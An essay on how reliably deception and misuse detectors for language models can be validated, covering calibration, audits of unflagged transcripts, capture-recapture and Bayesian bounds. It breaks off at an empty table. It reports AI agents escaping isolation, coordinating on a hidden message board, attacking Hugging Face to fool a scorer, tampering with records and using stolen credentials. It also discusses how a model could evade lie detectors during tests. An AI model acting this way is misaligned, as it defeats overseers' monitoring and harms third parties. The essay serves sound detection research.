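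Checkervarty didn't study deception, but the results on unseen lies suggest that deception is closer to instruction following than to high-stakes situations. For all three targets, transfer between kinds looked better with synthetic examples than with real ones, so a developer who estimates transfer from synthetic examples may be too optimistic. Broad training may also not be enough to catch lies that a model has been trained to tell. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 28 sources still missed a median of 60% of such lies.

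### When the model or its settings change

A guarantee can also fail when the cases stay the same but the model runs differently. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied eight small language models on multiple-choice and classification tasks. They kept the trained models and the questions the same but varied the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible answers, and the quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory.

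Doula and Mühlhäuser tested conformal prediction under 12 settings, which combined three levels of precision with four temperatures. For one setting on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the method was meant to include the right answer 90% of the time. It left out the right answer 9.8% of the time when they calibrated it under that same setting, but 36.1% of the time on average, and 49.2% at worst, when they calibrated it under the other settings. The effect varied across models and tasks, and in some cases the error rate hardly rose or even fell.

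One remedy is to calibrate a threshold separately under each setting and use the lowest, since it misses the fewest cases. The target miss rate then holds under each setting, provided that calibration and future cases are exchangeable within it, but the detector raises more false alarms.

These experiments used output probabilities, which temperature alters directly. Temperature doesn't change the activations for a given text, so activation probes should be less sensitive to it, although it does affect which text the model writes. Quantisation and further training change the activations. An operator can then run the old held-out texts through the new model and recalibrate with little effort. This works only if the new model's positives still resemble those texts, and a retrained model may deceive in ways the old one never did.

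### Leaving out one family at a time

Leave-one-family-out testing estimates how a detector will do on kinds of case it hasn't seen. A family is a group of cases with a common origin, such as one type of lie or one technique for attacking a model. For each family in turn, the tester trains the detector and chooses the threshold on all the others, then counts misses on the family left out. A random split of the transcripts would put cases from each family in both the training and test sets, so it would measure performance only on familiar kinds.

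Families are the independent units here, so 10,000 transcripts from 12 families give only 12 independent results. Suppose a detector fails on a family when it misses more than 10% of that family's cases. If it fails on none of the 12, the zero-miss formula gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on the share of families where it would fail. In the worst case under that bound, the detector would miss every case in 22% of families and 10% of cases in the rest, so its average miss rate on new families would be 30%. With no failures in 59 families, the worst-case average would be 14.5%.

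The formula strictly requires one detector, fixed in advance. Leave-one-family-out testing trains a different detector each time, on overlapping data, so the results aren't independent and the bounds are only approximate. For a sound bound, the tester has to train on some families, freeze the detector and threshold, and test once on the rest. Each family also needs enough cases to show whether its miss rate is below 10%. At 95% confidence, that takes at least 29 independent positives with no misses. Misjudging some families' miss rates would weaken the overall bound.

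Conformal calibration can give each family a single score, as it did for scenarios earlier. A family's score is the highest threshold at which the detector misses at most 10% of the family's cases. If the operator sets the detector's threshold to the lowest score from 19 families not used in training, the chance that it misses more than 10% of the cases in a new family, exchangeable with those 19, is at most 1 in 20.

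The studies above that tested detectors on unseen kinds of case come close to this design but use few families. Goyal and colleagues trained on one type of lie and tested on three others, Hopkins and colleagues split their lie types in half, and Checkervarty left out one kind at a time but had at most six kinds for each target.

Even with many more families, the bound would assume that they were sampled at random. Researchers instead choose families they can elicit and label, as they do with model organisms. Kumar planned a data set of deliberate underperformance but dropped it because the models mostly didn't comply. A model that deliberately underperforms without being instructed to could easily belong to a family that researchers find hard to create.

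Researchers choose how to group cases into families. In the work of Hopkins and colleagues, the cases where a model denies having an ability and the cases where it plays chess badly on purpose could count as one family or two. If they count as two, leaving out the chess cases still keeps the very similar denial cases in the training data, which makes transfer look easier.

Selection can also make a detector look worse. Researchers who want to expose a weakness may pick families on which they expect the detector to fail, so a high failure rate among published families doesn't prove an equally high rate in deployment.

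### What would settle the question

A measured miss rate does not always hold for unseen kinds of case. The linear probe's rate clearly failed to hold on long prompts. The rate might still hold for a better detector trained on more varied data.

To show that a detector's miss rate holds for new kinds of cases, a developer could freeze the detector and its threshold, publish a predicted limit on its miss rate, such as 10%, and then test it on families of cases that other people discover later. New attack techniques would suit this test because they appear regularly and nobody could have chosen them to favor the detector. If the miss rate stayed within the 10% limit in each of 59 successive families, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it would exceed the limit in no more than 5% of similar families. Far fewer families could show that the detector is unreliable. If it exceeded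 the limit in three of the first five, the developer could say with the same confidence that it would do so in at least 19% of similar families. Both figures assume that the families are independent draws from a stable population, which would stop being true if attackers started to adapt to the detector.

Such a test is feasible for misuse. For deception, the new families of cases would have to come from models that nobody had trained or told to deceive, and their labels couldn't depend on the detector. The agent incidents of 2026 are a start, but there are too few.

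## Can misses be counted in real use, where true cases are rare?

An operator who counted misses in deployment wouldn't need test cases that resemble real ones, because the cases would be real deceptions or attacks, in their actual proportions, on the current model. But the operator would first have to find the ones the detector didn't flag.

### What reviewing alarms leaves out

Misses can't be counted when only flagged cases are checked, a problem medical researchers call verification bias. Suppose doctors order a biopsy only for patients whose blood test is positive. The biopsies show how many of those patients are healthy, but not how many patients with a negative blood test are ill. Every patient with a confirmed illness in the hospital's records had a positive blood test, so the test appears to miss nobody.

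The same thing happens when reviewers read only the transcripts that a detector flags. Suppose it flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 transcripts, and the reviewers find that 80 of these are positives. If the detector missed M others, then

miss rate = M / (80 + M)

The reviewers' records would be the same whether the detector missed no true cases (a miss rate of 0%) or 8,000 (a miss rate of 99%).

Figures for what monitoring caught also leave out what it missed. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the monitoring missed half of such attempts, the true share could be up to 0.02%, and if it missed 90%, up to 0.1%.

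Two-stage systems have this bias built in. In one design that Kramár and colleagues tested, a language model judges only the prompts whose probe scores fall in a middle band. Prompts that score below the band pass without this second check, so the language model's verdicts provide no information about positives among them.

### Auditing the unflagged transcripts

Reviewers can estimate misses directly by reading a random sample of the 990,000 transcripts that raised no alarm. If they read 3,000 and find no positives, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the share of positives among the 990,000. That still allows up to 990 missed positives. With only 80 caught, the miss rate could be as high as 990/1,070, or about 92.5%.

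To get a useful bound, the operator has to work backwards from a target miss rate to the number of reviews needed. With 80 catches, a miss rate of at most 10% allows about nine misses. Nine in 990,000 is about 1 in 110,000, and ruling out a higher rate takes roughly 330,000 reviews that find no misses.

| Upper bound on the miss rate, at 95% confidence | Reviews needed, with no positives found |
|---|---|
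| 50% | 37,000 |
| 20% | 148,000 |
| 10% | 334,000 |

The last figure is somewhat too high because the rule of three doesn't correct for a sample as large as a third of all the unflagged transcripts. Reviewers who never read the same transcript twice would need to read about 280,000. At three minutes each, that would take 14,000 hours.

The amount of review needed rises quickly as positives become rarer. If reviewers had confirmed 8 positives instead of 80, a single miss would put the miss rate at 11%. To show with 95% confidence that there were no misses, they would have to read 95% of the unflagged transcripts.

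A small audit can still show that a detector is bad. If reviewers found one positive in their 3,000 transcripts, the operator could say with 95% confidence that the detector had missed at least 17 positives in all, a miss rate of at least 17%.

### Reading more where scores are high

If most missed positives score just below the threshold, reviewers can save effort by reading more of the transcripts there. They then weight each positive by one divided by the chance that its transcript was sampled, so a positive from a group in which they read one transcript in ten counts as ten.

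| Detector's score | Transcripts | Reviewed | Positives found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Middling | 90,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Low | 890,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 890 | 0 |

In this invented audit, 20,000 reviews give an estimate of 16 misses among 96 true cases, or a miss rate of 17%. If the true number of misses is 16, the estimate has a standard error of about 9.5 misses. A sample spread evenly over all the unflagged transcripts would need about 150,000 reviews to be as precise.

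The saving depends on few positives having low scores. Suppose there are 50 more in the bottom group. Reviewers who read 1,000 of its 890,000 transcripts have a 94.5% chance of finding none of the 50, and would then report a miss rate near 17% when the true rate is 45%. In the other 5.5% of audits, they find at least one, and each one found counts as 890 misses, which pushes the estimated miss rate above 90%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but hardly any single audit gets close to the true number.

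A bound has to allow for positives that score low. If reviewers find no misses in 1,000 transcripts from the bottom group, there could still be about 2,670 misses there, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 97%. The plain audit of 3,000 gave a tighter bound because it put more of its reviews in that group. With weighting, an estimate needs fewer reviews, but a bound that holds wherever the positives score still depends on how many low-scoring transcripts reviewers read.

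Low scores on true cases are a realistic worry. Kumar took a probe trained on factual lies and tested it on answers from MASK, where the deceptive answers usually scored below the honest ones. An auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts first would have tended to reach the honest answers before the deceptive ones.

It may be safer to choose transcripts by something other than the detector's score. One possible criterion is whether any model has ever solved the task. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An auditor who read more of the runs on these tasks would have found the board sooner, regardless of the detector's scores.

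### Comparing the finds of two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch has tags. This is called capture-recapture. Colombi and colleagues mention that software engineers use a version of it to decide when to stop looking for bugs.

An operator can apply it to two detectors that both read all the traffic. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 positives among the first detector's alarms and 60 among the second's, and 48 are on both lists. The first detector caught 48 of the second's 60, or 80%. If it catches the same share of all positives, then

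total positives = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

and the first detector misses 20%. The two lists contain 92 different positives, so about eight escaped both detectors. Nobody had to read an unflagged transcript.

The 60 cases the second detector found can serve as test positives for the first detector, which missed 12 of them. Even if the 60 were independent draws from all the positives, the 95% upper bound on the first detector's miss rate would be about 30%.

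The two detectors' misses probably aren't independent, because a positive that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. Suppose there are 100 further positives that neither detector can catch. The first detector still catches 80, the second still catches 60, and 48 are still caught by both, so the first detector's estimated miss rate is still 20%. But it now misses 120 of 200 positives, or 60%.

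The miss rate estimated from two detectors' overlap can be too low even when each detector has some chance of catching every positive. Suppose two detectors each independently catch 90% of 100 easy positives and 10% of 100 hard ones. Each finds about 100 positives, with about 82 in common, so the estimated miss rate is 18% while the true rate is 50%. If the detectors specialise in different kinds of positive, they have few finds in common and the estimate comes out too high.

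Kramár and colleagues' figures for Gemini give an idea of how large the error might be. Their selected probe did worst on attacks spread over several turns and on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to classify requests, also did worst on these, missing 14% of the first kind and 21% of the second. But by themselves, these shared weaknesses would cause only a small error. If the test had equal numbers of all five kinds of attack, and misses were independent within each kind, capture-recapture would put the probe's miss rate at 15.7% instead of the true 16.5%.

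The error is larger when the linear probe is paired with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On long attacks, the probe missed 99% and Flash Lite missed 55%. With equal numbers of short and long attacks, the probe's estimated miss rate would be 42%, while its true rate would be 56%. Both calculations are optimistic if the two detectors also tend to miss the same prompts within each kind of attack, which can't be determined from average miss rates.

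The method also fails if the second detector runs only on what the first flags. Every positive it confirms is then one the first already caught, so the first appears to miss nothing. The operator has to run the second detector on all the traffic, or at least on a random sample of it.

### Planting known positives

Airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons into scans of real bags. An operator could similarly send harmful requests through ordinary accounts and count how many raise an alarm. The operator knows which requests were planted, so nobody has to search for misses. If the detector catches all of 59 independent planted requests, that gives the usual 5% bound on the miss rate.

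Planted cases test more than the detector's weights. They will also show if a software update stops the detector from reading long prompts, or if an alarm never reaches the person on call. OpenAI says it is adding new signals and tripwires to its research systems, along with automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work.

The bound covers only the kind of positive that the operator planted. The long attacks used on the Gemini probes were realistic in length and surroundings, but a real attacker may phrase the request differently or spread it over several conversations.

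Deception is harder to plant, because someone has to get a model to deceive, and the model may detect that the situation is artificial. Anthropic tried to reproduce cybersecurity incidents that its own models had caused. In every case, the models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. Detectors that read activations face a further problem, because a model's activations may be quite different when it treats its environment as simulated than when it treats the harm as real.

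### When the reviewer is wrong

Everything so far relies on reviewers who recognise a positive when they read one. Their mistakes have different effects depending on the direction.

Reviewers who wrongly label harmless transcripts as positive can greatly inflate the estimated miss rate. If they do this once in 10,000 transcripts, an audit of 334,000 produces about 33 false finds. Scaled up to all the unflagged transcripts, these become 99 apparent misses, which puts the estimated miss rate at 55% even for a perfect detector. A second reviewer can correct these errors with little work, because there are only about 33 transcripts to check.

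Overlooked positives are harder to correct. If reviewers overlook the same share of positives among flagged and unflagged transcripts, the counts of caught and missed positives shrink by the same factor, and the miss rate stays the same. But the measured miss rate will be too low if they overlook a larger share of the unflagged ones, perhaps because an alarm makes them read more carefully. Suppose they recognise 90% of flagged positives and 30% of unflagged ones. The bound from the 334,000 clean reviews then rises from 10% to 25%. An operator can reduce the difference in recognition rates by mixing the two groups and not telling reviewers which transcripts raised an alarm. Adding known positives to the mix would show what share reviewers overlook, at least for positives of the kinds included.

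Reviewers can often recognise misuse from the text, but hidden intent may leave no trace there. If no reviewer can identify a certain kind of deception, the audit cannot measure how often the detector misses it, however many transcripts they read.

A model's written reasoning can help auditors find cases a detector missed. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in 2025 that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought could be far more effective at catching cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI found that when its agents tried to fool an automated grader, they were highly explicit about it in their chains of thought. But an audit that relies on such statements still overlooks deception that the model doesn't write down.

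Long transcripts are hard to review even when they contain the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a review of about 1,300 transcripts from those OpenAI agents, many of them millions of tokens long. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had three researchers working on the review for six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

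The AI reviewers found 96 transcripts in which an agent ran one command but made the record show another. They missed others, including one by the agent that had started the message board. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocuous description. The first AI reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second reviewer thought the first might have overstated how concerning it was. The counts also depended on the criteria. In one count, at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier counts with looser criteria gave around 50%.

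METR spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, 334,000 reviews would cost about $100 million. An audit would cost far less per transcript, because it needs only a yes or no for each one and most transcripts are much shorter than METR's.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

The agents in those transcripts were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software using a particular weakness. Many had impossible tasks. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

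These agents misbehaved without anyone telling them to or training them as test cases. If a detector flagged all 700, it would be tempting to apply the rule of three and announce a miss rate below 0.43%. That would be valid only if the 700 were independent, and they were closer to one unit:

- About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran the same internal research model.
- Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it.
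- Hundreds of agents switched to the attack after one of them found a way in and another confirmed that it worked.
- Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

If misses are even modestly correlated, 700 agents provide much less evidence than 700 independent cases would. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 699 × 0.1, or about 71, so the agents are equivalent to roughly ten independent cases and the upper bound on the miss rate is 26%. If the whole attack counts as one case, the bound is 95%.

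The incident could still provide a good estimate of how many of these particular agents a detector misses. A detector that missed most of them would have failed on a real case, and detecting any number of role-play lies would not make up for that failure.

METR used a method close to capture-recapture to check that its set of agents was nearly complete. It took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the transcripts that had produced them, and concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. But most of the transcripts came from a search for the board's address, which would have missed any agent that misbehaved without using the board.

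OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, one of its monitors, a model that reviews risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It could still have missed nearly half of them. OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, so the incident isn't a held-out test of it. Both monitors read text and actions rather than activations.

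An alarm also has to lead to a response. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents using an earlier message board, and the response team advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that being able to detect misbehaviour in one transcript isn't the same as raising useful alarms across millions.

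It isn't clear whether anyone has run a detector that reads activations on the July transcripts. Unless someone saved the activations, this requires running the research model on the transcripts, and OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers. Another model could process the same transcripts, but its activations would reflect how it represents the agents' behaviour, which may differ from what the agents were representing when they acted.

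Anthropic has run internal detectors over real training transcripts. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes tests of the model, has a section on monitoring activations at large scale during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, an automated system looked for activation patterns corresponding to concepts such as deception. It flagged sampled transcripts in which such a pattern was in the top 1%, then grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that patterns related to concealment and strategic manipulation appeared when earlier versions of the model misbehaved.

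Internal signals can accompany real misconduct. But flagging the top 1% of transcripts by score yields the same number of flags however many true cases there are, and reviewing only those transcripts doesn't count the misses among the rest. It is unclear whether any developer has published a miss rate for an activation detector in real use.

Records of more incidents would help if developers kept them consistently. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious. If 40 of these were independent and a detector finalized beforehand caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 7.2%. This test would be possible only if companies kept the activations or the model that produced them.

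A detector's misses can only be counted from incidents that were discovered some other way. Victims' reports can be used for this, much like a second detector's findings, but victims mostly notice damage, and a successful deception may cause no visible damage.

Some kinds of incident may not have appeared yet. If there are 20 possible kinds, Colombi and colleagues' bound for unseen categories is ln(20/0.05)/40, or about 0.15, so a kind that makes up about 15% of incidents could be absent from 40 independent ones. This calculation needs a limit on the number of kinds. Colombi and colleagues prove that without one, no useful bound fixed before seeing the data can hold for every population. A bound can then come only from the pattern of incidents seen so far, including how many kinds have appeared only once or twice.

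## How much confidence the combined evidence can support

A detector that catches all 59 of its test positives gets a 95% upper bound of 5% on its miss rate. Anyone deciding whether to rely on it needs to know how confident to be that it will miss fewer than 5% of real cases. The bound alone isn't enough to determine this, because that confidence also depends on what they believed before the test and on whether the test cases represent the real ones.

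### From confidence to belief

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, which says how likely each possible miss rate was before the test, and updates it on the result. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n catches and no misses, the belief that the miss rate is below b is then

belief = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹

With n = 59 and b = 5%, this is 95.4%. Belief and confidence nearly agree here, which may be why people confuse them, but the agreement depends on the prior. In the earlier example, where 990 of 1,000 detectors missed 6% of positives, fewer than one in five of the detectors with a perfect result were good.

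Even if we are 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, the detector could still miss many future positives. With the uniform prior, a detector that has caught all n positives so far has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + j + 1) of catching the next j as well. After 59 catches without a miss, it has a 50% chance of missing at least one of the next 60.

### The debate about software that must not fail

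Engineers met the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that if software has run for t hours without failing, an observer who began with no opinion about its reliability should give even odds that it will fail within the next t hours. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take more than 100,000 years.

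A strong prior would shorten the test, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify one. If all n earlier products built by the same method met the requirement, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next product a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it, which is only 92% after ten successes. Adding a long test without failures to such a record increases confidence, though not dramatically. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 nevertheless highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, while acknowledging that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

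Claims about detectors are far more modest. A bound of 5% or 1% takes dozens or hundreds of positives, so the length of the test is seldom the main obstacle. Looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had set any fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made very long tests practical, and that confidence then depended more on other doubts, such as whether the test equipment and the rule for recognising a correct result could be trusted. For deception detectors, the corresponding doubts are about the labels and the choice of cases, and collecting more transcripts of the same kind does not remove them.

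Some engineers refuse to assign probabilities to design faults because they think people are tempted to deceive themselves with such numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it. They consider it a benefit if the calculation shows little ground for confidence.

### Working with the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, addresses the problem of justifying a prior. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

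Suppose the assessor has belief θ that the miss rate is at most ε and wants to claim that it is at most b, a looser limit. The worst prior puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n catches and no misses,

belief = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

The table uses ε = 1% and b = 5%.

| Belief beforehand that the miss rate is at most 1% | Belief in the 5% bound after 59 catches | Catches needed for 95% belief |
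|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 72 |
| 10% | 56% | 125 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

In the last row, the worst prior puts all the belief just above 5%, and no amount of testing can distinguish that from 5%.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that the worst prior depends on the claim. They calculate the lowest probability that software will handle its next demands without failing. If the claim for the first row is instead that the detector will catch the next 60 positives as well, their formula gives a worst prior with the doubtful half of the belief at a miss rate of about 2.5%, and the chance of 60 more catches is 45%. A detector that misses 2.5% is more likely to pass the first test and then miss something later than one that misses 5%, which would probably have failed the first test.

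These calculations assume that the positives are independent. Salako and Zhao also let the assessor doubt this, and found that without enough initial confidence, a long run of successes eventually lowers the assessor's belief in the system. In an invented example, an assessor is 90% sure that a detector misses 1% of lies, each independently. The alternative is that the detector has a 10% miss rate because it has a 10% chance of missing every lie in the test and otherwise catches them all.

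The first detector catches all n lies in a test with probability 0.99ⁿ, and the second does so with probability 90%, however large n is. The assessor's belief that they have the first detector falls from 90% to 85% after 59 catches without a miss, and to 33% after 299, because a detector that misses one lie in a hundred should have missed some by then. One miss among the catches would have ruled out the second, all-or-nothing detector. Similarly, Salako and Zhao found that a record with some failures can sometimes justify more confidence than a clean one.

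### The limit set by doubt about transfer

All these beliefs are about the population that the tester sampled. Let q be the belief that the test positives represent the real ones, in the sense that the miss rate in deployment is no higher than in the test population. If the test justifies 95% belief in the bound for its own population, then

belief in the bound for deployment ≥ 0.95 × q

At q = 0.5, the evidence guarantees a belief of only 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5%. A perfect result on a million test positives would raise the 0.95 to nearly 1, but the guarantee still could not exceed 50%.

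The formula rests on three assumptions:

- The prior is one, such as the uniform prior, for which the test result gives 95% belief.
- The belief in the test bound is the same whether or not the test cases are representative, and q is the belief in transfer after seeing the result.
- Nothing is known about the miss rate if the test cases aren't representative, so that possibility adds nothing to the guarantee.

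The third assumption makes 0.95q a lower limit on confidence in the bound, not a best guess. If q = 0.5, someone who thinks the bound has a 20% chance of holding even if the test cases are unrepresentative would have 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575, or 57.5%, confidence in it. Someone who can limit how far the two populations differ can instead use the earlier shift formulas, which loosen the bound rather than lower confidence in it.

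For the floor to reach 95% belief in the deployment bound, q must be above 95%. Having 97.5% belief in both the test bound and transfer would be enough. With a uniform prior, 71 catches and no misses give that much belief in the test bound. Belief in transfer needs different evidence, such as a record of whether earlier bounds held on new kinds of case. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, 38 successes in a row would justify 97.5% belief that the bound will hold on the next kind of case.

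That calculation assumes the next kind is drawn from the same population as the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a new product may differ from the old ones in an important way nobody has seen before, and that software engineers had no convincing measure of similarity. Detector researchers don't have one either. Transfer from role-play lies to a scheming model's lies is a larger step than transfer between two kinds of role-play, and 38 successes at the smaller step may be weak evidence about the larger one.

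### When a clean result shows nothing

A test result should change someone's mind only if it was more likely under one hypothesis than another. Kaur applies this to attempts to get harmful output from a model. Let u be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model is unsafe, and s the chance if it is safe. After n independent attempts that all fail,

odds that the model is unsafe = earlier odds × ((1 − u) / (1 − s))ⁿ

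The factor in the last bracket, raised to the power n, is the likelihood ratio. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security vendor, but the formula follows from Bayes' rule. The rates in the next examples are Kaur's illustrations rather than measurements.

If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. If both rates are 90%, a failed campaign leaves the odds unchanged, however skilled the attackers are. These calculations count whole campaigns, so a red-teamer who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has made one attempt.

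Testers can estimate u by running the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better than the reference model did.

For the same reason, a large test of prompted lies may provide little evidence that a probe detects strategic deception. Suppose one probe responds to deception and another responds to instructions to lie. Both would catch lies that a prompt requested, so a perfect score on 5,000 of them wouldn't show which probe was tested. Kumar's probes on Gemma 3 seem to have been the second kind. Even a small test of lies that nobody requested would distinguish the two much better.

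The required likelihood ratio depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator for whom releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, it should approve the model only if the evidence divides those odds by at least 100. Reaching that threshold takes 915 clean trials when distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 9,204 when distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05%.

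### Weak and strong hopes

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several audit tools and can be useful even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, a detector supports claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a particular goal.

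A likelihood ratio shows how different these standards are. If m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a lie by (1 − m)/f, and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by m/(1 − f). Suppose a probe misses 60% of lies and has a 2% false-alarm rate, close to the median that Hollinsworth and colleagues found on model organisms. If the probability of a lie starts at 1%, an alarm multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to 17%. Without an alarm, the odds are multiplied by 0.61 and the probability falls only to 0.6%. Such a probe could help auditors decide where to look, but they could take little reassurance from the absence of an alarm.

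The absence of an alarm is strong evidence that a model is honest only if the detector rarely misses lies. Suppose an auditor thinks it 50% likely that a model is lying when it denies a hidden goal. For the absence of an alarm to reduce this to 5%, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate may miss at most 5.2% of such lies. This is much harder to achieve if the auditor doubts that the miss rate measured in tests applies to the denial in question. Suppose that rate is 5%, but the auditor gives only even odds that it applies and assumes a certain miss otherwise. The effective miss rate is then 52.5%, and the absence of an alarm reduces the probability of a lie from 50% to only 35%.

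An auditor who starts with a suspicion of 10% could lower it to 5% with a detector that misses 47% of lies. Most of the assurance would then come from whatever justified the low initial suspicion.

Cooney and colleagues give reasons for pursuing each hope. The weak hope has support because auditors ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes, and because a model might have a bad goal without being aware of it. The other hope has support because the most dangerous models may need to know their goal in many situations to carry out a coherent plan. Evidence that a model held a harmful goal would also suggest that it will try again, whereas a single harmful action could be a mistake that won't recur.

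In an appendix, they sketch what a full argument for the strong hope would need. Their example claim is that a model has less than a 5% probability of believing that its goal is self-exfiltration (copying itself out of its developer's control). The argument rests on a miss rate measured in a game between a red team and a blue team, and on assumptions that connect the game to deployment. They identify three gaps.

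First, as explained earlier, the red team can use only lies that some method can already detect. Having several ways to establish a belief might also make the lie easier for other methods to detect, and nobody knows by how much.

Second, a model could recognise that someone is testing a lie detector, make its lies easy to catch during the test, and save subtler ones for deployment. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this problem. They think it may be more tractable than other kinds of deliberate underperformance, because the red team can check whether a lie evaded the detector and could train models to evade the detector as well as possible.

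The third gap is that red teams have far less computing power and data than the developers of the largest models. Training at that larger scale could produce lies that are harder to detect than any a red team can produce. Letting the red team train directly against the detector might compensate for this, but it isn't clear how much.

Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods because their detectors did poorly on trained model organisms. They consider the weak hope plausible, but they don't know whether a fully satisfactory argument will ever be possible.

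### What a second detector adds

Developers can run several detectors and raise an alarm if any of them fires. If two detectors each miss 10% of positives and their misses are independent, both miss the same positive 1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same positives, the second adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 10%. In between, with a correlation of ρ between their misses,

combined miss rate = 1% + 9% × ρ

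so a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%. The false-alarm rates can add up, so two detectors at 1% each may together raise false alarms on 2% of harmless cases.

Safety engineers tried a similar approach with software, asking separate teams to write programs for the same task. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Separate teams made similar mistakes. Even programs with nothing in common would tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others.

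Suppose one positive in ten is hard to detect, and each of two detectors misses 91% of the hard positives and 1% of the rest. Each detector then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 8.3% of all positives get past both. Two probes that learned from the same prompted lies could easily share a weakness like this. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may add more than a second probe, because it uses different evidence.

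The safest way to bound the combined miss rate of two detectors is to test them together. Bounding it at 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 independent positives, each caught by at least one detector. Testing each detector separately on 29 positives can bound each miss rate at 10%, but multiplying those bounds to get 1% assumes that the detectors' misses are independent, which the tester needs to show. Even a bound from joint testing may not transfer to a new kind of deception, which could defeat both detectors.

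### Claims and what they require

Gao sorts claims about activation monitors into three levels. The lowest is that a probe can rank unseen cases. The middle is that it improves on a good monitor given only the visible text. The highest is that it works as an alarm, with a threshold fixed in advance, acceptable error rates on enough independent cases, and evidence that these rates hold on new data. Two of Gao's four test settings reached the middle level, and the other two reached only the lowest.

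A scale with more levels is useful for miss rates. The claims in the table run from easiest to hardest to support, and the numbers assume 95% confidence.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
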